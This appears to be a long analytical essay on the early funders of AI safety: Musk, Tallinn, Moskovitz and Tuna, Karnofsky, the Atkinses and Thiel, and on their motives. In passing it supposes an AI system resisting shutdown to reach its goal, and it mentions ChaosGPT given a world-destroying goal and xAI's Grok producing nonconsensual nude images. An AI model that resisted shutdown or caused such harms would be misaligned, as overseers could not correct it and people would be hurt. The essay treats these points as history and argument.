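According to the podcast, Musk stood up at the end and promised $10 million. FLI announced the gift on January 15, along with his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, referring to an open letter that many of them had signed. He added, "I agree with them", and committed the money to research on keeping AI beneficial. Siegel (2015) published the statement that day in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*.

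If Musk meant what he said, his statement explains why he gave better than why he feared AI. He had already been calling AI dangerous for months, so he did not need the researchers to persuade him. But until then he may have lacked a group of respected scientists who wanted to work on the problem. MIRI and FHI had worked on it for years, and he does not seem to have given either a large sum. His fear most probably dates from the talk with Hassabis, whatever he had thought in college, and the researchers' endorsement probably determined when he gave and to whom. The statement was also a press release, and a donor who wants to reassure AI researchers has good reason to present himself as following their lead.

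If the endorsement mattered, so did Tallinn's money. He had set out to make the worry respectable, he helped to fund the meeting where leading researchers took it up, and the largest gift AI safety had yet received came out of that meeting. This is how the amplification claim would work with two sincere donors. The researchers did make up their own minds, and some were already interested in the subject. Selman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who both helped to organise the conference, had earlier chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the main professional association in AI. But bringing them together with Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk took money, and Tallinn, an earlier donor, provided some of it.

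### What the $10 million bought

On July 1, 2015, FLI announced its first grants, which divided about $7 million among 37 research groups, roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy co-funded them. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, the Fortune article that named Gates, Vanian (2015) stressed how practical the projects were. One group would study who is liable when an autonomous machine, such as a robot that runs a red light, causes harm. Another wanted computers to explain their decisions so that a person could discover, for instance, that a profitable trading program was breaking the law. Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants, compared the researchers to a safety engineer at a nuclear plant whose colleagues work on making the reactor more efficient.

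Some of Musk's money went to these projects, which AI researchers and lawyers could take up without sharing his fear that AI might replace humanity. Liability for self-driving cars was also relevant to Musk as head of Tesla, though nothing suggests that he chose that project. FLI ran the programme, so once Musk had given the money, its view of which research was worthwhile mattered more than his.

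A speaker in The Last Invention says that the conference went "a very long way to mainstreaming AI safety in academia", because researchers saw that safety could mean technical work as well as calls to stop. This judgment comes from people who attended the conference and are proud of it, but it is plausible, since the grants gave academics money and a respectable description of the subject. The effect of Musk's money can't be separated from the effect of the meeting itself.

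### From research grants to OpenAI

Four months after the gift, Musk was discussing a laboratory of his own. Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed him on May 25, 2015, that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation." In June Altman proposed a laboratory that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement" and suggested five people to govern it, including Musk and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December.

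These exchanges appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The parties to the lawsuit had reasons to choose the emails they released, but the writers had no lawsuit in mind when they wrote them. Musk seems at least as worried about who would own AI as about AI itself. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". That April, in answer to a journalist's question, he told an aide that people should approach AI with caution and keep its power out of the hands of any one company or person, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI."

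Musk held his ideas about how to do this rather loosely. Early in 2016, someone whose name is redacted warned him that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that "open" meant only that everyone should benefit. Five minutes later, Musk replied only "Yup". This could be a sensible response to a good objection, but it also suggests that beating DeepMind mattered more to him than openness, which he had been praising in interviews.

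Musk gave OpenAI about four times what he gave FLI, which suggests OpenAI was the higher priority, but he gave only a small part of what he had promised. He had urged his partners to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI later put his donations at less than $45 million, against more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune (2024). Musk had put them at $100 million but reduced that to about $44.8 million in a deposition, according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026). Accounts of the trial mostly say $38 million.

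### His motives under oath

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose. Testifying in April 2026, he said that nobody who hoped to profit from AI should control it, because it could otherwise end up "killing us all". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he later acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he started in 2023, is run for profit. He also told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting people ahead of machines.

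Musk also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety. Isaacson described the meeting in 2023, including Musk's suggestion that the government regulate AI, but he quoted only Musk about it. The meeting is therefore poor evidence of Musk's motives, though his public call for regulation in October 2014 shows that he already held the view he says he gave Obama.

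Savitt argued that Musk cared at least as much about profiting from AI as about its dangers, and implied that he worried more when somebody else was in charge. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), Savitt said in his opening statement that Musk had wanted a for-profit company with more than half of it for himself, had tried to merge OpenAI with Tesla, and had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million while the founders were still discussing its future. Musk testified that he had wanted control only for a time, to keep the work going in the "right direction". Savitt did not try to show that Musk's fear was fake, but this was not necessarily a concession that it was real, because OpenAI's founders professed the same fear and he could hardly mock it in front of a jury.

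Altman is a better witness on this point because his emphasis changed but his opinion apparently didn't. In 2023, while Musk was publicly attacking OpenAI, Altman called him "a jerk" but said, "I think he does really care". At the trial he said he was still grateful for Musk's early help and attributed the later attacks to jealousy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. These statements are compatible, because someone can sincerely fear AI and also be jealous of the people building it.

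KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The outcome did little to clarify Musk's motive. A man who believes that AI could kill everyone, and who trusts himself more than his rivals, will want to control it, but so will a man who wants to be rich and powerful. Musk's behaviour after 2015 fits both descriptions. The evidence from before the gift favours the first, but only for the period in which he had little to gain.

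### What the belief did not decide

In March 2023 Musk, like Tallinn, signed FLI's pause letter. In his deposition he said that it "seemed like a good idea" and denied that he was trying to slow his competitors. But he arranged to see Isaacson that same month, and when they met he said he was founding an AI company because he had to work on AI safety. He planned to make AI safe by building one that cared about truth and understanding the universe. He hoped such an AI would preserve humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe. WIRED notes that researchers at other labs have called xAI's safety culture "reckless", and in early 2026 its chatbot Grok flooded Musk's social network with nude images of people who had not consented to them.

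Musk does not seem to have made another gift to safety research on the scale of his 2015 donation. That single gift may largely explain why Weiss-Blatt puts his share of FLI's funds at nearly 90 percent. Both he and Tallinn feared AI and put money into companies that were building it, but Tallinn went on giving to safety groups for years.

This is a problem for the reply's third premise, that belief in the danger caused the gift. Musk would probably not have given FLI $10 million if he had thought AI harmless. Yet he held the belief for more than two years before he paid for any safety research on record. He acted on it in that time by buying shares and trying to block a sale, and afterwards by founding laboratories. The belief made him want to do something, but what he did each time depended on who offered him a plan. In January 2015 that was Tegmark, who had a room full of researchers and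 a nonprofit ready to distribute the money. By May it was Altman. Without the conference, Musk would very likely still have spent a great deal because he feared AI, but little of it might have gone to AI safety researchers.

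## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: a fortune whose adviser changed his mind

Unlike Tallinn and Musk, who became worried about AI and then looked for something to do about it, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna decided to give away a fortune before they looked for causes. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give most of their wealth to charity. Tuna was 25 and the youngest person to sign, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The couple founded Good Ventures the next year. Nothing suggests that AI played a part in either decision.

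Moskovitz described their method in a 2023 podcast interview, Ferriss's *Dustin Moskovitz, Co-Founder of Asana and Facebook*. He preferred "cause agnosticism", which meant comparing causes to find where he could do the most good, whereas many philanthropists start with something they already care about, such as education or the climate. A cause had to be important, neglected by other donors, and one where money could make progress. He said this often leads to choices that look strange, because the next gift does the most good where few others are giving. The couple probably gave more to fighting malaria than to any other cause, but they also funded work on farmed animal welfare and on disasters that could end or cripple civilisation.

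The couple had others do much of this comparing. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient Giving, which the couple co-founded. Coefficient began as GiveWell Labs, a project GiveWell announced in September 2011 to study causes it could not assess with its usual method. GiveWell looked for charities that were proven, cost-effective and able to grow, and work on a danger that might be decades away could hardly meet those criteria. GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy, and the couple's fortune has supplied most of the money it has directed, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

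Under this arrangement, an argument about AI could lead to a grant by convincing an adviser the donors trusted, without first convincing the donors. The reply's first two premises don't cover this possibility, because they are about what the donor believed and why. For Good Ventures, we also have to ask what Holden Karnofsky believed, since he led Open Philanthropy when it took up AI.

### What Karnofsky held against SIAI

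Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He summarized his new views in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and told the story at length in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. Both are recollections, but he wrote them within two years of changing his mind, and his 2011 emails to Tallinn confirm that he had held some of the main views he later gave up.

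Michael Vassar, Carl Shulman and others from a community that later became part of EA introduced him to the subject, which he found fascinating. Even then he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible, that it could transform society, and that there was no particular reason to assume its goals would match ours. He also thought the problem deserved more serious attention than it was getting. He calls his earlier self a "skeptic", which makes his reversal sound larger than it was. He already thought AI could be dangerous, but he doubted that SIAI understood the problem and that anyone should fund its work on it.

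In 2012 he set out these doubts in a long post on LessWrong, the web forum where many of SIAI's supporters wrote. One objection, which he had illustrated for Tallinn with Google Maps, was that SIAI's warnings assumed agents, which act on the world themselves to reach a goal. He expected people to build tools instead, which report an answer and leave the decision to a person. He put this point to other SIAI supporters, and none gave him a good explanation of why advanced AI was likely to be an agent. Friends of his in technical jobs outside the community often found the idea of a tool natural.

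It mattered more to him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed SIAI's views. He assumed that a subject this important would have experts, and that if they ignored SIAI they probably had strong reasons they hadn't bothered to publish. The tool argument was his best guess at those reasons. The two objections therefore depended on each other. If AI researchers turned out to have no particular answer to SIAI, he would have less reason to defer to them or to trust his guess about what they were thinking.

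He also had a low opinion of SIAI as an organisation because its staff and supporters seemed to him to overrate their abilities, make unrealistic plans and resist any measurable test of their views. Another reason, which he did not give in the post, was that the staff seemed to think they might build artificial general intelligence themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

His last objection was to an argument he kept hearing from SIAI's supporters, who said the stakes were so high that even a minute chance of success made SIAI the best charity. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives is worth as much as saving a thousand people for certain. This is usually called Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger makes a wild claim about astronomical stakes instead of showing a weapon. Karnofsky wanted positive evidence that a gift would help.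 For a while he thought this was his main disagreement with SIAI's supporters, although SIAI itself had coined the term and consistently opposed such arguments.

### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on AI and could tell him what their colleagues thought. He didn't hear the strong counterarguments he had expected. Most of the colleagues seemed uninterested in SIAI's questions, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons to dismiss them.

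His team began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014. In June he wrote that he was trying to find out whether researchers' inactivity came from justified confidence or was a "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". He guessed the second, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right. This is some of the best evidence about his reversal, because he wrote it before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and before he had settled on an answer.

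Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same case as SIAI, though more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, the textbook author, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the criticisms he read compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. As with Musk, the book's arguments probably did little to change his mind, since he had heard most of them before, but other people's response to them did.

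Karnofsky paused the investigation until after the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, and the reports he heard from it removed most of his remaining doubt. He concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, though he didn't take the researchers' open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, since its wording was broad.

Some of his other reasons were technical. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and he now thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also assumed that people would be able to see how an AI reached its answers, but deep learning made that look extremely hard. MIRI, the renamed SIAI, was better run than before. He also thought more highly of the EA community, which made him more willing to believe that its members had thought their arguments through.

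By early 2015 he had decided that the risk was real. He now believed that the subject had no established experts because it didn't belong to any existing field. Their lack of endorsements had once put him off Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI, but he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about the subject more, which made them the nearest thing to authorities.

Karnofsky's reasoning is more coherent than it may seem. He had accepted the basic case since 2007 and had held back largely because he thought better-informed people must know what was wrong with it. Failing to find good counterarguments is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but it removed his main reason for holding back. His sample was the weak point, because he relied on friends, on what they told him about their colleagues, and on a conference whose organisers chose the guests. A researcher who thought the whole subject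 silly was less likely to spend four days discussing it.

Donors had also helped create the evidence that impressed him. Tallinn had paid for part of the conference, and Musk was among the public figures who had praised the book. Karnofsky had doubted the subject mainly because respectable people didn't take it seriously, and Tallinn had set out to change that. This is probably the clearest support for the amplification claim in the record of the main donors, because one donor's money helped persuade the adviser to donors with a much larger fortune. The evidence could still be sound. Researchers can say what they really think at a meeting funded by a donor, and without such a meeting Karnofsky might have kept deferring to objections that nobody held.

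### The first grants

Later in 2015 Open Philanthropy agreed to help fund the research grants that FLI announced that July, the first AI grant in Karnofsky's account. He hesitated because Musk's gift and the attention around it might have meant that AI no longer needed the couple's money. Open Philanthropy then contracted with Daniel Dewey, who had overseen the grants for FLI, to survey the field. Over the same months Karnofsky changed his estimate of how soon AI might transform society, which made the cause more appealing to him. In 2016 he publicly called AI an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

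Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board that year and stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Open Philanthropy began supporting the Georgetown centre in 2019. These grants all came after Karnofsky had accepted the danger from AI, so at least the donors' adviser was persuaded before they gave.

Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give great weight to its leaders' judgment, and Karnofsky wrote that his shift from sceptic to advocate was "a major factor" in its taking on AI. This makes the counterfactual easier to judge than it is for Tallinn or Musk. The couple had promised to give the money away whatever happened, and GiveWell could recommend malaria charities that would have used it. If Karnofsky had remained a sceptic, AI safety would probably have received much less from them, at least for some years. The longer-term effect is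 harder to judge, because colleagues might have made the case in his place.

### What Moskovitz and Tuna believed

Moskovitz gave his own account much later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025. (Asana, which he founded after Facebook, sells software for managing work.) He had been investing in AI since 2012, when he put money into a company called Vicarious. Around then, he and Tuna were starting to give "near" the EA community, where AI risk was "a big deal". He remembered thinking, "That's sci-fi, it's not going to turn out like this." He assumed that developers would keep a dangerous system disconnected from the outside world and turn it off if something went wrong.

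He now calls that idea "so dumb", because developers connected their systems to the internet almost immediately. He had also assumed that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal, until somebody wrote ChaosGPT, a program with instructions to destroy the world. Around the time of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, he thought such systems couldn't do mathematics and would "never scale". He later reviewed such statements and found he had been "totally wrong".

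The dates don't fit the reply, because the couple had been funding AI safety for four years by 2019, and ChaosGPT did not appear until 2023. At least some of what convinced Moskovitz happened after he had started giving, so his own account doesn't establish that he believed before he gave, which the first premise requires.

He may still have accepted part of the case by 2015. A person can doubt that language models will lead to powerful AI and still think some other kind of AI might be dangerous. A donor who looks for neglected causes can also fund work on a risk he considers small. In a June 2015 email, Altman suggested him as one of five people to govern the future OpenAI, which is a slight hint that others thought he was interested. But Moskovitz didn't say when he stopped being dismissive, and he was recalling events up to thirteen years old. He may have run some of them together, since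 he said that in the GPT-2 era he thought of language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase that their critics made famous only in 2021.

By the time Moskovitz spoke to Ferriss in 2023, he plainly took the danger seriously and could make the case for worrying about it himself. He feared that AI would help someone engineer a pathogen, and he thought a powerful system might resist being shut off because that would keep it from reaching its goal. He considered these outcomes less likely than Yudkowsky did, and he compared safety work to wearing a seatbelt on a trip one expects to survive. He seemed most worried about competition, because even if one company was careful, others could skip the safety work to save time and money. He also said he put little weight on far-future generations, since he expected the threats to come soon enough to affect people alive today. He seems to have thought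 through the arguments himself, but the interview is evidence only of what he believed eight years after the first grant.

Tuna has left even less of a public record of how she came to think AI dangerous. She helped found Open Philanthropy and has chaired it, and Moskovitz was also running Asana while the two of them were choosing causes, so her judgment in 2015 may have mattered more than his. His story is sometimes taken as the couple's, but there is no good reason to assume that she was dismissive when he was, or that the same events persuaded her.

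Moskovitz has also indicated how much the couple relied on their staff. He told Stratechery that while he ran Asana, he would disagree with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but not have time to argue his side. He stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025 partly to spend more time on such questions. So for some years the staff probably made grants that he might have opposed if he had been less busy. The couple could always overrule the staff, and Good Ventures later withdrew from some kinds of work. Until then, though, the couple's trust in their staff may explain more of the AI grants than their own opinions do.

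### Evidence or company

If the couple relied on Karnofsky, the answer depends on why he changed his mind. Evidence may have overcome his scepticism, or he may have drifted towards the views of the people around him and steered a fortune with no fixed purpose in the same direction.

A good deal supports the first of these. He had known the community since 2007, enjoyed its blogs and attended SIAI's Singularity Summit in 2011, yet he resisted its conclusions about AI for years and attacked SIAI on its supporters' own forum. He had said what bothered him most, the silence of the experts, before he learned that they had little to say. He had no obvious financial reason to change his mind, since the couple could have gone on paying for his advice about malaria. They also took him on while he was still a sceptic, so they can't have picked him to reach a conclusion about AI that they already wanted.

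Karnofsky's technical reasons have also held up. In 2016 he thought that agents might be easier to build than tools. In his 2025 interview, Moskovitz described using Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes software, hands tasks to other agents and does hours' worth of human work before it needs help. This suggests that Karnofsky had noticed something real, though it doesn't show what persuaded him in 2014.

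But Karnofsky's circumstances changed at the same time as his opinions. After moving to San Francisco he met more people from the EA community, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's FHI before joining Open Philanthropy. Many of Karnofsky's employees also identified with EA. He raised the question of social influence himself and called it a "relatively minor" factor. But people are poor judges of how much their friends have influenced them, so his estimate can't settle the question.

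Karnofsky also seems to have counted some evidence twice. His new view of AI made him think better of the EA community, because it had noticed an important danger early, and he then became readier to trust the community's arguments, including those about AI. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had driven one another. Each step is reasonable alone, but if the reception of Bostrom's book raised both his estimate of the danger and his opinion of EA, and that opinion then raised his estimate again, he counted the reception twice.

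Between 2013 and 2015 Open Philanthropy applied its three tests to many possible causes and ended up favouring most of those that already excited people in EA, including farm animals, pandemics and AI. Karnofsky took this as a sign that the community had good judgment. A critic would answer that the result was unsurprising, because people close to EA had applied tests that EA itself liked. An assessment by people with no ties to EA would have been more informative.

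Evidence probably did change Karnofsky's mind, but most of it was evidence about other people: what researchers thought, whom they ignored and how they received a book. It reached him through friends and through a meeting that donors worried about AI had helped pay for. When someone forms opinions this way, it is hard to separate persuasion from the influence of the new people around him. The case still counts heavily against the idea that donors invented the concern about AI to make money. It is much weaker evidence that the money was merely an effect of the ideas, because earlier money had helped those ideas reach him in a respectable form.

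### The Anthropic investment

Moskovitz bought his stake in Anthropic in 2021, in the company's first funding round. Unlike Tallinn, he has no dated statement of alarm from long before he invested. He told Stratechery that over the previous five years he had watched AI develop and decided "This is it, I've got to focus." If that is right, he became fully convinced at about the time he bought the shares. The grants of 2015 to 2019 came before he bought the stake, so it can't explain them. His older investment in Vicarious doesn't explain them very well either, since he held it while he was dismissing the danger.

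His choice of Anthropic is consistent with a sincere worry about AI safety. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. He and his advisers also knew many people there. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and later went to work there, as Fortune reported. These ties can't explain his views in 2012, but they make it harder to see the couple as detached outsiders in their later decisions about AI.

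Moskovitz's 2023 pledge to give any return on his Anthropic investment to philanthropy now matters much more. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, though Nolan reports that its value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. If Moskovitz keeps his pledge, he won't be personally richer for having backed the company. But the couple's charitable budget will be larger if Anthropic does well, so the conflict of interest remains.

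Moskovitz has had a financial interest in Anthropic, and in 2025 he was also attending its board meetings as a non-voting observer. He said that he and his colleagues often discussed whether funding an AI company, or even safety research, also helps to create dangerous abilities, and that he didn't feel "super resolved" about it. Asana, his other business, charges for its main product by the number of users, and he agreed that effective AI could leave its customers needing fewer employees. A critic could therefore accuse him of wanting AI to slow down for Asana's sake or to speed up for Anthropic's. Because his business interests could be used to explain either position, they don't explain much about his views.

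The conflict matters more now that the field is divided over Anthropic. Some prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Good Ventures is the largest funder of a field that includes these critics, and one of its two founders has backed Anthropic since the company's first funding round.

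## The first institutes: money given before or apart from the worry about AI

The essays that persuaded Tallinn and the book that Musk recommended came out of SIAI and FHI, two small institutes funded by earlier donors. If the reply holds for the whole field, those donors must have believed that AI was dangerous before they paid anyone to study it. Brian and Sabine Atkins, SIAI's first backers, funded an institute that intended to build a superhuman AI. Peter Thiel, its main donor from the mid-2000s, later became an opponent of AI safety. James Martin, whose money started FHI, cared about humanity's future in general.

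### A plan to outrace nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), dated January 1, 2000, set out how Yudkowsky, then 20, meant to create an intelligence greater than any human's. He would start with a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than its authors but capable of the recursive self-improvement that later worried Tallinn. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005. The year before, he had started a mailing list whose members, according to its charter (*LIST: Singularitarians*), aimed to bring about the Singularity, meaning the arrival of superhuman intelligence, "as fast as possible".

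He was in a hurry because he already feared human extinction, though not from AI, which he saw as the remedy. He thought the technology most likely to wipe out humanity was nanotechnology, which would build machines molecule by molecule and which armies would turn into weapons. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." In case nanotechnology came first, he proposed designing space stations where some people could survive.

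Yudkowsky guessed that he needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He hoped the Singularity would become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires. He didn't count on small donors, because he believed that charities typically get 80 percent of their money from a few large donors. He also wanted to be ready to fight or evade AI regulation. His plan relied on a few rich people, as critics say AI safety always has, but he wanted their money to speed up AI.

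Within months, Yudkowsky found a backer in Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians' mailing list. The list was an online community of transhumanists, who hope to radically improve human bodies and minds through technology. A 2005 Wikipedia article, which a blogger reposted as *Yudkowsky* (2005), says that both men had taken part in the list for several years. In July 2000 they founded SIAI with Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins.

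### What the Atkinses thought they were funding

Until 2006 SIAI described its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology compiled from public records. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that is benevolent towards people. The Atkinses were therefore paying for an attempt to build AI, though its builders at least said the AI should be safe.

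Brian Atkins seems to have taken safety seriously. In an email of October 24, 2000, he wrote that by the Singularity Yudkowsky meant "a friendly one", and complained of AI researchers "doing clueless stuff" that was much more likely to end badly. Two weeks later a member of the mailing list asked whether SIAI had thought about safety and whether it could turn its AI off if something went wrong. Atkins (2000) replied that he thought about safety every day. He said SIAI had no plans for an off switch but intended to remove all the risks it could before using the "on switch". He was confident this would work because SIAI would have "perfect control over the initial conditions" and could run simulations. He also mentioned a rival project that he thought had some chance of "waking up" by 2003.

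Others on the list were more alarmed than he was. James Rogers called most plans for releasing a powerful AI grossly negligent and wanted strict limits on the computing resources such a system could use. Atkins answered in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000) that over the next 20 years there would probably be no "Turing Police" to track down all the AIs that hackers and scientists would dream up. On the same day, a critic named Eugene Leitl asked Atkins and Yudkowsky to reconsider whether they would end up with what they were trying to build.

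Atkins's position in late 2000 was roughly that careless people would build a dangerous AI unless careful people built a good one first. Altman made a similar case to Musk in 2015, and it led to OpenAI. Atkins's position includes a belief that AI could be dangerous, so the reply's first premise may be true of him. But these emails date from two to four months after he helped found SIAI, so they can't establish what he believed when he agreed to pay for it. None of them gives Sabine Atkins's opinion.

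### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's donors, that SIAI set out to accelerate AI and began working against its risks in 2005. That date is probably too late. In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had his first doubt in 2000 and changed his mind completely in late 2002. (The chapter also dates FHI to 2003 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to 2013, both too early.)

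In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that from 1996 to 2000 he aimed to get "any superintelligence, as fast as possible". He thought he had a proof that this was safe. He reasoned that if anything is truly right, a superintelligence would discover it and do it, and if nothing is right, building the machine couldn't be wrong.

His first doubt concerned the second case. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls thinking that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Such people would have a reason to back a rival project that respected their wishes, and he hated the idea of a fight over who built the AI. He didn't dismiss the problem as minor, partly because of his funder, Brian Atkins. He thought Atkins would "probably prefer not to die", and that it would be dishonest to build something that ignored this while Atkins was paying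 for the work.

So a donor did influence the start of the worry, because Yudkowsky felt he owed it to Atkins, who had been generous, to build an AI that wouldn't kill him. But nothing suggests that Atkins asked for research on the danger, which is the kind of influence critics have in mind.

He then began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality, and by 2001 he was treating this as a contingency plan in case his proof was wrong, which he thought unlikely. SIAI's public documents support this part of the story. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice from around April 2001, SIAI said it was analysing Friendly AI and beginning to promote it to other projects. That June it published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI. But he still intended to start writing the program as soon as SIAI had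 enough money.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says he finally changed his mind partly because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produced it without foresight. For the story, he invented a mindless physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen. With three examples instead of two, he saw that each confined the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes. He called this an optimization process. Such a process does not have to produce a good outcome or evaluate whether the outcome is good. A powerful AI would steer towards whatever its design specified. When he looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools that nobody would use.

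In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he dates this realisation to late 2002 and says he decided to stop trying to build an AI until he knew how to make it safe. He had assumed that careful effort would be enough, but he now thought that even the best available project, run by well-meaning people, could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky warns that his memory of these years is poor, that people who were there have already corrected him once, and that he isn't sure of the order of events "let alone what year". He also tells the story to teach a lesson about admitting mistakes, so he has a reason to make his younger self look foolish. He may have worried more in 2000 than he later remembered. The dated documents from 2000 and 2001 are better evidence than the essays, and they show at least that he was working on the danger well before 2005.

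### Two years of free time

The Atkinses stopped paying on November 7, 2002, around the time Yudkowsky says he changed his mind. His letter to supporters, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002), quotes Brian Atkins's announcement that the couple had run into a long series of personal financial problems. Atkins stressed that they still thought SIAI "well worth helping", and both stayed on its board. So they stopped because of their finances, not because the institute had turned from building AI to worrying about it.

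According to the letter, they had paid Yudkowsky $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on their property, which he thought would cost about $32,000 a year to replace. If they did this from the founding, their support was worth about $70,000 in total.

That was probably enough to matter. In the 2000 plan he said he would soon have to cut his work to "very part-time" unless somebody funded him, and in the 2002 letter he said nobody could realistically do it part-time. The draft on intelligence and evolution that led towards his idea of optimization dates from April 2002, when he was living on the Atkinses' money. With an ordinary job he might have reached the same conclusion years later, or lost interest before he got there.

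But unpaid people on the mailing list were already warning of the danger, and he could have written a science fiction story while holding a day job. The institute may even have delayed his change of mind, because it existed to build an AI and he was its chief designer. He admits that he flinched from saying "I'm not ready to write code", since people in his field looked down on anyone who said it. The money probably led him to change his mind sooner, but it doesn't explain the direction of the change, because his position gave him a reason to go on as before.

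He had little to gain from alarm, either. When he changed his mind he was looking for somebody to pay him $24,000, and by his own account he was giving up the promise that most impressed people. Donors were slow to give. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the Singularity Institute's bulletin for supporters, reports that the largest gift of March and April 2004 was $7,000, from Edwin Evans. A fundraiser later that year took three months to collect $35,000. The worry grew from 2002 to 2005 while there was hardly any money, which is hard to explain if donors paid for its invention.

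### Peter Thiel

In February 2005, SIAI moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. That December, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, offered to match other people's gifts up to $100,000. The fundraiser reached that limit in February 2006, and he joined SIAI's board of advisers the same month. According to Timelines, Thiel and later his foundation remained important funders of the institute until 2015.

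It is less clear what he thought he was funding. Yudkowsky had changed his mind by then, but SIAI had not entirely stopped trying to build AI. From 2007 its stated purpose was "to develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to encourage a community of researchers. That year it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, his open-source attempt to build such a system. Goertzel had written in 2000 that he had no big concerns about an AI turning evil of its own accord and worried more about evil people using it. SIAI was also running the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began in 2006. A donor who simply wanted superhuman AI to arrive could have found good reasons to support SIAI.

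Thiel's investment in DeepMind points the same way. Yudkowsky introduced him to two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who got the chance to pitch their company to him through one of the Singularity Summits. He became its first investor. Campos and Schiff call DeepMind the first AI company with the stated mission of developing AGI. An institute that was supposed to worry about AGI had thus helped a company raise money to build it. The introduction also led, without anyone planning it, to Hassabis warning Musk about AI in 2012.

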